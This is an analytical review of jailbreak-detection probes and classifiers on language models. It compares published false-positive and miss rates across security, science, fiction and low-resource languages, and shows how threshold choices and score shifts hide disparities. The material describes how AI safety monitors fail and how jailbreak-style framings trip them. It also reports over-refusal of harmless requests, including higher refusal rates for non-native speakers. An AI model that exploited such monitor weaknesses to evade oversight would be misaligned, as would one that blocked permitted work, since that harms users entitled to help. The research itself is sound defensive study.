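To compare the probe fairly with text-reading classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set each threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of conversations from WildChat. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) collected these conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. The collection has 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, of which 478,498 (46%) are in English, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) reports that it covers 68 languages.

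This is a better basis for a threshold than an English-only collection because over half of the conversations are in other languages. If a probe gave high scores to a widely used language, such as Chinese or Russian, it would quickly exceed the 0.1% allowance and the developers would have to raise the threshold.

A small language has almost no such effect. The calibration fixes the total number of flags, however unevenly they are spread across languages. On the full WildChat collection, 0.1% is about 1,040 conversations. If a language had 1,000 conversations and the probe flagged 50 of them, its flag rate would be 5%, but those 50 would be less than a twentieth of the flags allowed.

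The 0.1% isn't purely a false positive rate either, because WildChat includes some jailbreak attempts. Its users also may not be typical. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* warns that the dataset has trouble capturing real use across languages, since it only includes conversations from people who opted in to a free service. The count of English conversations also doesn't separate dialects such as African American English from standard English.

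### Google's probes and the weight of a false positive

Kramár and colleagues compared several kinds of probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash, including the simple average, the design that keeps the highest-scoring tokens, and attention probes, which learn how much each token should count in the average. The probe they selected for further experiments computes such a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

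They then chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of the error rates on their validation data:

loss = Σ wᵢ · errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The weight is 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on hard negatives, which here are harmless security requests. One extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary prompts counts as much as 10 points of missed attacks or 25 points of false positives on hard negatives. Kramár and colleagues explain that attacks are very rare in real traffic, and that they consider it acceptable to flag a hard negative occasionally.

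This is sensible for most users, but security testers routinely write prompts that count as hard negatives. According to the paper's list of datasets, hard negatives appeared in the training and test data but not in the validation data, so they could not affect the choice of threshold despite their weight of 2.

The table gives results on the test data. The second row is for a probe of the same design, with missed attacks weighted 1 instead of 5. The last two rows are for language models that read the text with a detection prompt.

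| Detector | FPR, ordinary prompts | FPR, security questions | FPR, multi-turn security talk | Miss rate, short attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 11.48% | 8.58% |
| Same design, misses weighted 1 | 0.21% | 2.01% | 1.64% | 16.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 19.67% | 8.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.71% | 13.11% | 16.01% |

The selected probe flagged harmless security questions roughly 10 times as often as ordinary prompts, and harmless multi-turn security conversations roughly 16 times as often. The ratios were even larger for the language models, so the gap isn't unique to probes.

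Giving missed attacks less weight led to a stricter threshold, which produced far fewer false positives but missed almost twice as many short attacks. The gap in false positive rates between security questions and ordinary prompts shrank from 6 percentage points to 1.8, but security questions were still wrongly flagged about ten times as often. A security tester would presumably care more about the smaller gap than the unchanged ratio.

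The hard-negative rates are imprecise because the test sets appear to be small. Nearly all the published percentages are consistent with sets of 149 security questions and 61 conversations, which would mean the selected probe made 10 and 7 errors. The 95% intervals would then be about 4% to 12% for questions and 6% to 22% for conversations. Both are clearly above 0.7%, but they overlap too much to show that the probe has a higher error rate on conversations than on single questions.

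The "ordinary" test prompts were also all about coding. Kramár and colleagues used other topics for validation and kept coding for the test, to see how the probes performed under different conditions. The 0.7% rate therefore applies to coding prompts, and the rate for prompts about recipes or homework could be lower. Google has put misuse probes informed by this work into production, but these figures come from tests, not live traffic.

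### Harmless questions from scientists and security workers

Anthropic provides less evidence on professional registers than Google does. Cunningham and colleagues say in one sentence that the flag rate on benign scientific requests was "higher for the probe" than for text-reading classifiers, but they give no number. That sentence does not compare scientific requests with ordinary ones.

The remark is still informative because all the classifiers in that comparison had the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the others without flagging more ordinary conversations, so its flags must have been more concentrated on science.

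Sharma and colleagues compared science with other traffic, using text-reading classifiers from 2025. The false-positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a much harder benchmark written by experts. They attribute the higher rate to the classifiers' limited capability in advanced chemistry. They also found that larger classifiers generally had fewer false positives when catching the same share of attacks.

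The researchers also tested 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, because most people don't send chatbots exam questions. The model refused 3.6% of these, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the 0.38% they added on general traffic. Some of those blocks may have been correct, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had selected the conversations only by whether they requested chemistry information, so harmful requests could have been included.

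These results make it likely that Anthropic's probe flags harmless science more often than harmless small talk. They don't show that scientific wording is the cause, because neither company tested the same request in both technical and plain language. Some of the gap must come from the subject. For example, one of Google's hard negatives asks how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax happened, and nobody can ask that without mentioning a cyberattack.

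Some false positives can also be deliberate. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that many would be harmless. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which in its tests cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. Anthropic does not say whether this classifier is a probe, so it is unclear how much the same change in policy and training data would affect one. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin in cybersecurity and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless work.

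A safety margin is easier to justify for a subject than for a language. Questions about advanced virology are riskier than questions about cooking, but a cooking question is no riskier in Yoruba than in English. If a detector flags the Yoruba version more often, the difference is probably unintended, and the developer may not know about it.

### What an average can hide

When the overall false positive rate is as low as 0.05%, a small group's rate can be far higher, because the group barely affects the overall rate.

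A hypothetical system receives 10 million harmless requests and flags 0.05% of them. One language accounts for 0.1% of the requests, and the system flags 5% of those. All the numbers except the 0.05% are invented.

| | Harmless requests | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small language | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| All other languages | 9,990,000 | 4,500 | 0.045% |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.05% |

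The small language adds 0.005 percentage points to the total, although its speakers' rate is about 111 times everyone else's. If the developers fixed the problem completely, the overall rate would fall from 0.05% to about 0.045%. That drop is smaller than the difference between Anthropic's text-only cascade (0.036%) and its system with the probe (0.050%).

The table treats every flag as a false positive, but a published flag rate also includes correct flags, which can hide an even larger disparity. If 2,500 of the 5,000 flags were on real attacks in other languages, only 2,000 harmless requests in those languages would have been flagged. The false-positive rate for those languages would be 0.02%, and the small language's rate would be 250 times as high.

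A language's FPR can't exceed the overall rate divided by the language's share of traffic. With an overall rate of 0.05%, the maximum is 0.5% for a language with a tenth of the traffic, 5% for one with a hundredth, and 50% for one with a thousandth. A system that flagged every request in a language with 0.05% of the traffic, and nothing else, would still have an overall rate of 0.05%. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's system behaves in this extreme way, but the published figure does not rule it out.

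The same limit is much looser at the first stage. Anthropic's probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, so it could in principle escalate everything in any language with a smaller share, which would include most of the world's languages.

Google's test data would not reveal such a problem either, even with a breakdown by language. If the 33,132 ordinary test prompts matched the mix of languages in the example, about 33 would be in the small language. At a rate of 5%, the probe would flag one or two of them, which is too few to tell a serious disparity from chance. With the same mix, the 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts used to train the probes would include about one in that language.

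## Harmless English prompts that sound harmful

One likely reason a probe flags one group's harmless requests more often than another's is that it relies on wording. This would penalise anyone whose ordinary writing resembles harmful prompts, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist planning a murder scene. Even a full breakdown by language and profession would not explain the difference, but researchers have tested the effect of wording in English by changing the wording and the meaning of prompts separately.

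### Prompts with the harm removed

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using one public collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts for each probe. On held-out prompts from the same two collections, the probes were more than 98% accurate. A naive Bayes classifier, which scores a prompt by how much more common its words and short phrases are in the harmful examples than in the harmless ones, was usually more than 95% accurate.

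This comparison shows that vocabulary is enough to sort these collections, but not that the probes rely on it. To test whether they do, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harm from the harmful prompts while keeping their grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across three models and four collections, the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts.

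GPT-4o then paraphrased some of the cleaned prompts. The table gives the share of harmless prompts flagged before and after. AdvBench and HarmBench are the collections of harmful prompts that GPT-4o started from.

| Model | AdvBench, cleaned | AdvBench, paraphrased | HarmBench, cleaned | HarmBench, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
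| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The requests were harmless both times, so phrasing seems to account for most of the difference. This is about as close as the English experiments come to showing a register effect. However, a language model also wrote the instructions in Alpaca, the harmless collection used to train these probes, so GPT-4o's paraphrasing may have worked partly by making the prompts sound more like Alpaca. If so, people who don't write like a language model would not see the same improvement.

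The probes also did badly on real prompts from unfamiliar collections. They flagged 5% to 21% of the ordinary instructions in the Dolly collection. When trained on other collections of harmful prompts, they missed more than half of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test set full of alarming words.

These were simple probes, trained on at most 500 prompts from each collection. The experiment shows how a probe can fail, but I would not expect error rates this high in production, because Google trained its probes on harmless security questions as well as ordinary prompts.

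### Alarming words in both classes

A probe can't rely on the word "kill" if the word is equally common in its harmful and harmless training examples. XSTest comes close to this balance, with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest using four base models, which have not yet been trained to chat. The main aim was to test whether the probes would still work on each base model's chat version and on its "distilled" version, which was trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. They mostly did, with the AUROC on XSTest changing by between −0.011 and +0.027.

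Tsatsos also compared the probes with classifiers that use only the text, and tested both on OR-Bench, which includes 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The last column gives the share of these harmless prompts that each probe flagged at its default threshold, an estimated probability of 0.5.

| Detector | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
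|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

On XSTest, the probes clearly beat the text-only classifier, even though Tsatsos ran every test on types of prompt they had not been trained on. Their lead was smaller on OR-Bench, at only 0.03 for the Llama probe. The probes flagged no more than 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so the flag rates of 29% to 42% are specific to harmful-sounding prompts. Some of those flags may be justified, because OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation and a few of its "harmless" prompts could be mislabeled.

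When Tsatsos set the thresholds to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in one dataset, XSTest, they caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another, OR-Bench, where toxic prompts tended to score lower.

Changing the model caused a similar problem. When Tsatsos moved the probes to the distilled models, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, although the AUROC on OR-Bench changed by at most about 0.04. This looks like a score shift caused by a new model instead of a new language. An operator who reused a probe after a model update could therefore flag many more harmless requests.

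### Harmful requests and their harmless twins

In a stricter test, *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in a similar form. The probes had been trained on separate collections of harmful and harmless prompts, as most probes are, and Schwarz applied them to the pairs without retraining.

In the first version of the paper, which tested three models, the AUROC fell from above 0.99 on the original kind of data to between 0.59 and 0.69 on 163 pairs. A revised version tested five models on 70 separately generated pairs, and the AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. The drop was substantial in both versions, but its size depends on the pairs.

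The revised version also reports results at fixed thresholds, which Schwarz chose to catch 95% of the harmful prompts in the original collections. At these thresholds, the probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

The probes scored the harmful request higher than the harmless one in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, depending on the model. But scores also varied a lot from pair to pair. Suppose two requests about explosives score 9 (harmful) and 8 (harmless), and two about fraud score 6 and 5. A threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request will also flag the harmless request about explosives. A register could also cause false positives if its vocabulary raised the score by more than a harmless purpose lowered it.

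At the same thresholds, the probes flagged at most 1.2% of the safe XSTest prompts, far below the 40% to 80% that Wang and colleagues found. The choice of threshold may explain much of the difference. Schwarz's thresholds were just low enough to catch most openly harmful prompts, while Wang and colleagues' probes used a default boundary between openly harmful prompts and ordinary instructions. XSTest prompts plausibly score between those two groups. A developer who tested Schwarz's probes only on XSTest would have concluded that they produced almost no false positives.

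The pairs are imperfectly matched. Language models drafted them, Schwarz alone reviewed the labels, and an automated judge found that the two requests had the same framing in only 72% of the paper's 450 pairs. Some of the remaining differences in wording may have helped or hurt the probes.

### Information beyond the words

Several results suggest that probes detect more than keywords. Schwarz trained word-count classifiers on the same collections as the probes. On the 70 pairs, the classifiers' AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, close to chance, while the probes' AUROC was 0.70 to 0.86. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar gap on prompts from other sources, with an AUROC of 0.873 to 0.886 for probes and 0.607 for a word-count classifier.

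A word-count classifier is a weak baseline, though. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, also compared probes with classifiers that use sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a small language model that summarise a text's meaning. They trained the probes and classifiers on the same examples and tested them on reworded prompts. Across 15 models, the median AUROC was 0.809 for a linear probe, 0.794 for the equivalent embedding classifier and 0.75 for word counts. The embedding classifier therefore achieved most of the probe's improvement over word counts using only the text.

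The probe had a clearer advantage on harmful requests presented within a persuasive argument, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's. It needed 2,000 training examples of each class to achieve this.

The results from training on matched pairs are weak evidence that Schwarz's probes had learned to recognise intent. The probes had an AUROC of 0.98 or more on held-out pairs after training on other pairs from the same set. But a word-count classifier trained in the same way reached 0.955, so the pairs must have contained words that gave away the answer.

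The underlying models may contain more information about harm than the probes extract. When Wang and colleagues asked the models whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time, including on collections where the probes had failed. Where a probe reads the activations may also matter. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), reading them after an added suffix about intent improved the AUROC on eight of nine unfamiliar datasets for a Llama model and on six of nine for a Qwen model. Neither result shows how many harmless prompts a better probe would flag.

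Probes seem to respond to both wording and meaning, and how much they rely on each depends heavily on their training examples. Researchers therefore have to test each register to find out whether it causes false positives, and they have tested only some.

### Security, science and medicine

The best evidence concerns security language. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that the company Reflection AI trained on more than a million labeled passages, mostly from long sessions in which a model uses tools. They set one threshold to flag at most 1% of the harmless sessions in their validation data and another to flag at most 5%, then tested the probe on other data.

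| Harmless test data | Flagged at the 1% setting | Flagged at the 5% setting |
|---|---|---|
| 750 security requests | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| 3,217 ordinary coding sessions | 0.09% | 0.56% |

The probe flagged the security requests about 22 times as often as the coding sessions at the stricter setting and 10 times as often at the looser one, in line with the roughly tenfold gap for Google's probe. The comparison is rough because a coding session can contain many messages, each of which could trigger a flag, so the gap per message is probably larger. The security requests also came from a benchmark designed to provoke false refusals, and nobody tested plain-language versions of them.

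Three language models that read the text flagged only 0.1% to 0.3% of the security requests at the stricter setting. They also caught fewer harmful requests, 53% to 62% compared with the probe's 68%.

Researchers have also tested probes on the vocabulary of biology and chemistry. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that probes like Anthropic's raise false alarms when sensitive biological terms appear in harmless conversations, even though the training data included many harmless examples from the field. They partly blame training methods that emphasise the highest-scoring tokens, which can let a few technical terms decide the result. Requiring several passages to score highly helped, but performance still worsened on long professional conversations full of technical terms.

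The risk for medical jargon is inferred, because none of these studies measured a probe's FPR on clinical questions. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that text-based filters can react to phrases such as "commit suicide" in harmless historical or medical discussions. Medicine also shares much of its vocabulary with biology, so a probe seems likely to make similar errors.

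### Fiction and role-play

Jailbreaks often use invented characters and scenarios, so a probe may learn to associate them with harm. Mishra and colleagues tested part of this with 300 harmless requests wrapped in typical jailbreak tactics. One was a question about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science, framed as part of a fictitious system upgrade for a "privileged AI". Latent Guard flagged a median of 43% to 67% of these requests across the models, depending on how the team trained it.

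More varied training data solved only part of the problem. A probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class, including many harmless prompts that sound alarming, handled alarming words much better. But when Mishra and colleagues set its threshold using only harmless prompts that sound alarming, it flagged 59% of the harmless requests written like jailbreaks, while the models themselves refused about 4% of them.

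These requests imitate jailbreaks far more closely than ordinary fiction requests do. Detectors might also wrongly flag a novelist who asks for help with a murder scene, but that is an inference from the more extreme ones.

### Slang and learners of English

It is unclear whether slang makes harmless prompts more or less likely to be flagged. Mishra and colleagues tested slang, dialect and misspellings only in harmful prompts, and grouped them with other surface changes, including technical terms and rephrased questions. Together, these changes lowered Latent Guard's AUROC by 0.08 when it had trained on 100 examples of each class, and by 0.02 when it had trained on 2,000. The reworded harmful prompts therefore scored lower relative to ordinary harmless ones. Harmless prompts containing slang might also score lower, or they might score higher if the probe has learned to associate slang with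 harm.

None of these studies tested a probe on harmless requests by learners of English, so the risk of false positives for them is also inferred. Detectors of AI-written text can treat learners very differently from native speakers. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a study of seven such detectors, one of which labeled nearly 98% of English-test essays by Chinese students as AI-generated. The detectors rarely made this mistake with native speakers. But they look for signs of machine writing, which gives no reason to expect the same errors from a jailbreak probe.

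*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three language models on questions about facts and common misconceptions. In the study, undesirable behaviour, which included inaccurate answers and refusals, was more common for users with lower English proficiency, less education or origins outside the United States. These results concern the models' own answers, not the decisions of separate jailbreak detectors.

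A refusal gap could still carry over to some probes. Mishra and colleagues found that Latent Guard's score generally follows the model's decision to refuse when the score is read just before the reply. If a model refuses harmless questions from learners more often, a probe at that position would probably flag them more often too. The score depends much less on that decision when it is read at the end of the user's instruction, so a probe there should show less of the gap.

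## An English-trained probe tested in other languages

Developers have far more labeled prompts in English than in Amharic or Yoruba. If a probe trained on English also worked in other languages, developers could use it on a multilingual chatbot without collecting harmful prompts in each language. If it worked less well in those languages, their speakers would face more false positives, more missed attacks, or both.

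Two studies tested this kind of transfer and reached conflicting conclusions. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) found that a measure of harm derived from widely used languages still separates harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages, although harmful prompts score lower there. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) found that much of the separation disappears in low-resource languages when the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones.

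Neither study reports false positive rates by language at a threshold set on English data. But the two findings predict different kinds of error, and a new threshold would correct only one kind.

### A direction that points towards harm

Aziz and colleagues used prompts from PolyRefuse, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built for *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* by running English prompts through Google Translate. This is a different team from the one that wrote *False Sense of Security*. The harmful prompts come from AdvBench and two similar sets, and the harmless ones are ordinary Alpaca instructions. PolyRefuse originally covered 14 languages, and Aziz and colleagues added nine more.

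The 23 languages are sorted by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ten languages with more than 1% each count as high-resource. The six with less than 0.1% each are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Each language has 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts, separate from the training prompts.

Their simplest detector needs no fitted weights. They average the activations of the harmful training prompts (μ_H) and of the harmless ones (μ_N), subtract, and scale the result to length 1:

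v = (μ_H − μ_N) / |μ_H − μ_N|.

The score of a new prompt with activations h is then h·v, a weighted sum like a linear probe's.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 3) for harmful prompts and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful prompt scores 4.8 and the average harmless one −0.2.

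Another language can change these scores in two ways. It can cause a score shift, where writing in that language adds, for example, (−1, −0.5) to every prompt's activations. All scores then fall by 1, and the gap of 5 between the averages stays the same. It can also change the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. If that difference is (2, −1) instead of (3, 4), it is nearly perpendicular to v, so the gap between the average scores shrinks to 0.4 and the detector loses most of its separation.

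Aziz and colleagues computed v from the ten high-resource languages together and tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The AUROC was above 0.85 for most languages and well above chance for all. On all three models, harmful prompts scored lower on average in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones.

The models' refusal rate fell much further than the AUROC. On average, they refused 87.9% of the harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Qwen refused only 4.4% of those in Amharic. Adding a multiple of v to Qwen's activations made it refuse more of the harmful prompts in low-resource languages, though the multiple had to be larger than in high-resource ones. The researchers concluded that the models often encode a prompt's harmfulness without refusing it.

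Because the scores had shifted, a threshold set on high-resource languages often worked poorly for low-resource ones, especially on Qwen and Llama. One or two labeled examples of each class from the target language were often enough to find a better threshold.

The conclusion that harm "remains decodable" depends on the harmless prompts being easy to tell from the harmful ones. The harmless prompts are Alpaca instructions, such as requests for a recipe or a summary, while the harmful ones are AdvBench requests for things like a bomb or a computer virus. Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifiers on two other collections of harmful prompts, MultiJail and IndoSafety, and the best classifier for Gemma averaged at least 90% accuracy across the harmful and harmless classes in each test. But neither collection has matching harmless prompts, so they used translated Alpaca instructions again,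 and none of their tests includes harmless requests that sound alarming.

### The same transfer with hard negatives

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), Balani and Panda tested transfer from English to nine languages twice, first with AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, much as in PolyRefuse, and then with XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts both contain alarming words. Even in English, thresholds set to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts flagged 27% to 31% of XSTest's safe prompts.

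For each run, they used 200 harmful and 250 harmless English prompts and translated them with NLLB-200, an open translation model. They fitted a logistic regression probe at each layer using only English activations, chose the layer with the best English AUROC, and applied that layer's probe to the other languages. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, both compressed to four bits per weight to fit on a small graphics card.

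| Language | Qwen, Alpaca | Qwen, XSTest | Aya, Alpaca | Aya, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
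| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

With Alpaca as the harmless set, the results agree with those of Aziz and colleagues. With XSTest, the French result hardly changes, but on Qwen the AUROC falls to 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic. The 95% interval for Amharic is 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may be no better than chance in that language.

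The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Aziz and colleagues claim only that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures, and they accept that some languages may need better representations. An AUROC of 0.79 on hard negatives is consistent with that position, though Balani and Panda are right that a probe with that score is far from a usable detector.

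### What changed besides the harmless prompts

Balani and Panda contradict themselves when describing the XSTest labels. They call the 200 harmful prompts "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones" and the 250 harmless prompts the "remaining safe prompts", which would leave no harmful prompts for the probe to detect.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes the collection differently. Its researchers wrote 250 safe prompts in ten categories, such as words with two meanings, figures of speech and historical events, then made small edits to produce 200 clearly unsafe contrasts. Balani and Panda's class sizes match these numbers, so they probably labeled the prompts correctly but described them wrongly. If both classes had contained only safe prompts, the English AUROC of 0.997 would have to come from some other difference between them.

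Switching from Alpaca to XSTest also changed the harmful prompts and the layer. The best English layer went from 13 to 23 on Qwen and from 3 to 20 on Aya. Some of the fall in Amharic could therefore come from using a later layer, where English and Amharic may differ more. Testing both sets of prompts at both layers would show how much of the fall is due to the layer.

A more serious problem is that, for every language except English, the probe trained on all 450 English prompts and was then tested on translations of the same 450. Qwen produces 3,584 activations per prompt, so a linear probe can fit almost any labeling of 450 examples. The French result may therefore be partly due to French translations producing activations close to those of their English originals, whose labels the probe had already learned.

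The probe could do much worse on new French prompts. Even in English, Tsatsos's probes scored only 0.878 to 0.931 on XSTest when tested on types of prompt absent from their training data. The collapse in Amharic could mean that the model no longer recognises the sentence, rather than that it specifically fails to register harm. The detector would be bad either way, but the fix would be different.

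Balani and Panda say that their probe detects harm rather than the decision to refuse, because it uses the last token before any answer. But Mishra and colleagues found that a detector's score near that position tends to follow the model's own refusal, and refusals fall in low-resource languages. Refusal probably doesn't explain the whole result, though, since the same kind of probe still reached 0.977 in Amharic with Alpaca prompts, and Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen hardly ever refuses harmful prompts in Amharic.

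### Translation quality

The drop in AUROC could come from bad translations rather than bad representations. To check this, Balani and Panda translated the XSTest prompts back into English and compared them with the originals using chrF, which scores the overlap in short runs of characters. Amharic scored lowest, at 55.5. Across the nine languages on Qwen, those with lower chrF tended to have larger drops in AUROC (correlation −0.75). Without Amharic, the correlation was −0.46 and no longer significant.

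The better evidence is a comparison of three languages with nearly the same chrF, about 68. On Qwen, the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. A language's resource level still predicted the fall on both models after adjustment for chrF (partial correlation about 0.7).

This makes it unlikely that overall translation quality explains everything. But chrF is a poor check of XSTest translations, because one word often determines whether a prompt is safe. One safe prompt asks how to make the writer's wife "explode with laughter". A literal translation could turn this into a question about making her explode. Translating that back with the same model could restore the English idiom and give a high chrF score.

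Of the 250 safe prompts, 50 deliberately use words with two meanings or figures of speech. If translation into Telugu turned some of these into nonsense or real threats, the "safe" label would be wrong, and the error would be counted as the probe's. Only Telugu speakers could check how often this happened.

PolyRefuse has a milder form of the problem, because its harmless prompts don't depend on double meanings. Aziz and colleagues used sentence embeddings to compare the original prompts with their back-translations, where a score of 100 means identical embeddings. Harmful prompts in the six low-resource languages scored between 88 and 94. This suggests the rough meaning survived but, as they note, doesn't show that the translations sound natural or that speakers would judge the requests equally harmful.

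In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) used more careful translations. Native speakers corrected harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and also rewrote them to suit local culture. The researchers then measured how much of the English gap between harmful and harmless prompts remained in these languages along the English direction. In the two-number example above, the gap fell from 5 to 0.4, so 8% remained.

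For the literal translations, between −7.4% and 8.6% of the gap remained in eleven of the twelve reported combinations of model and language, and 27.3% remained for Swahili on Llama. A negative value means that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. The culturally adapted prompts gave similar figures.

This is hard to reconcile with an AUROC above 0.85. If harmful English prompts scored four standard deviations above harmless ones, and the gap in another language were 10% as large with the same spread, the AUROC there would be about 0.61. The results may conflict because the studies used different prompts, and because one used an English direction while the other pooled ten languages. Oppong and colleagues found weak separation even after native speakers had corrected the prompts, so poor machine translation can't be the only cause.

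### Tokens per word

A model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually has tokens for whole English words but only for fragments of words in languages that were rare in its training data. Balani and Panda counted the tokens in each translation per word of the English original. Qwen's tokenizer used 1.07 tokens per English word for Mandarin, 5.16 for Amharic, 5.34 for Hindi and 8.19 for Telugu.

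Splitting words into more tokens could weaken a probe because the model has to assemble each word from pieces that mean little by themselves, which leaves fewer layers to work out what the whole request is for. If the probe reads only the last token, information also has to travel further through the prompt to reach it. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown that it causes the collapse.

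Nine languages are too few to separate the effect of tokens per word on AUROC from that of resource level, because the two vary together. Languages with more tokens per word had larger falls in AUROC, with a correlation of 0.59 on Qwen and 0.72 on Aya, but only the Aya correlation was significant. When Balani and Panda adjusted for tokens per word as well as chrF, resource level no longer significantly predicted the fall. Tokens per word didn't significantly predict it either when they adjusted for resource level and chrF.

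Hindi is the clearest counterexample. On Qwen it needs slightly more tokens per word than Amharic, but the probe's AUROC fell by 0.069 in Hindi and by 0.416 in Amharic. Hindi has far more text online, so the model may have had enough training data to learn to combine the tokens into words.

A study of a larger set of languages gives some support to resource level as an explanation, although it measured a different direction. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) studied the direction in Qwen3-32B that separates the model's normal helpful manner from role-play. Across 31 languages, similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, where 1 means the same direction. Similarity rose with a language's share of Common Crawl, even after they controlled for tokens per word. Testing whether the same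 is true of harm would require a probe study of that size.

### Errors from a score shift

Adding harmful prompts to the earlier bell-curve example of a score shift shows both false positives and missed harmful prompts. Suppose scores for harmless English prompts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, an operator sets the threshold at 3.09. If scores for harmful English prompts have the same spread and the detector's AUROC is 0.997, as in the XSTest result for Qwen, their mean is 3.89 and the detector misses 21% of the harmful prompts.

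The table shows what happens at this threshold if every prompt in another language scores one standard deviation higher or lower.

| Scores in the other language | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation higher | 1.8% | 4% |
| Same as English | 0.1% | 21% |
| One standard deviation lower | 0.002% | 58% |

With the upward shift, the detector flags harmless users of that language 18 times as often as English speakers. With the downward shift, it almost never flags them, but it misses more than half of the attacks. The AUROC within the language is 0.997 in all three rows.

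An upward shift multiplies false positives by more when the threshold is stricter. At the 1% rate in the earlier example, the same shift multiplied them by only about 9.

*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) makes the same point about probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly. A probe can keep a high AUROC in a new language but be consistently overconfident or underconfident there.

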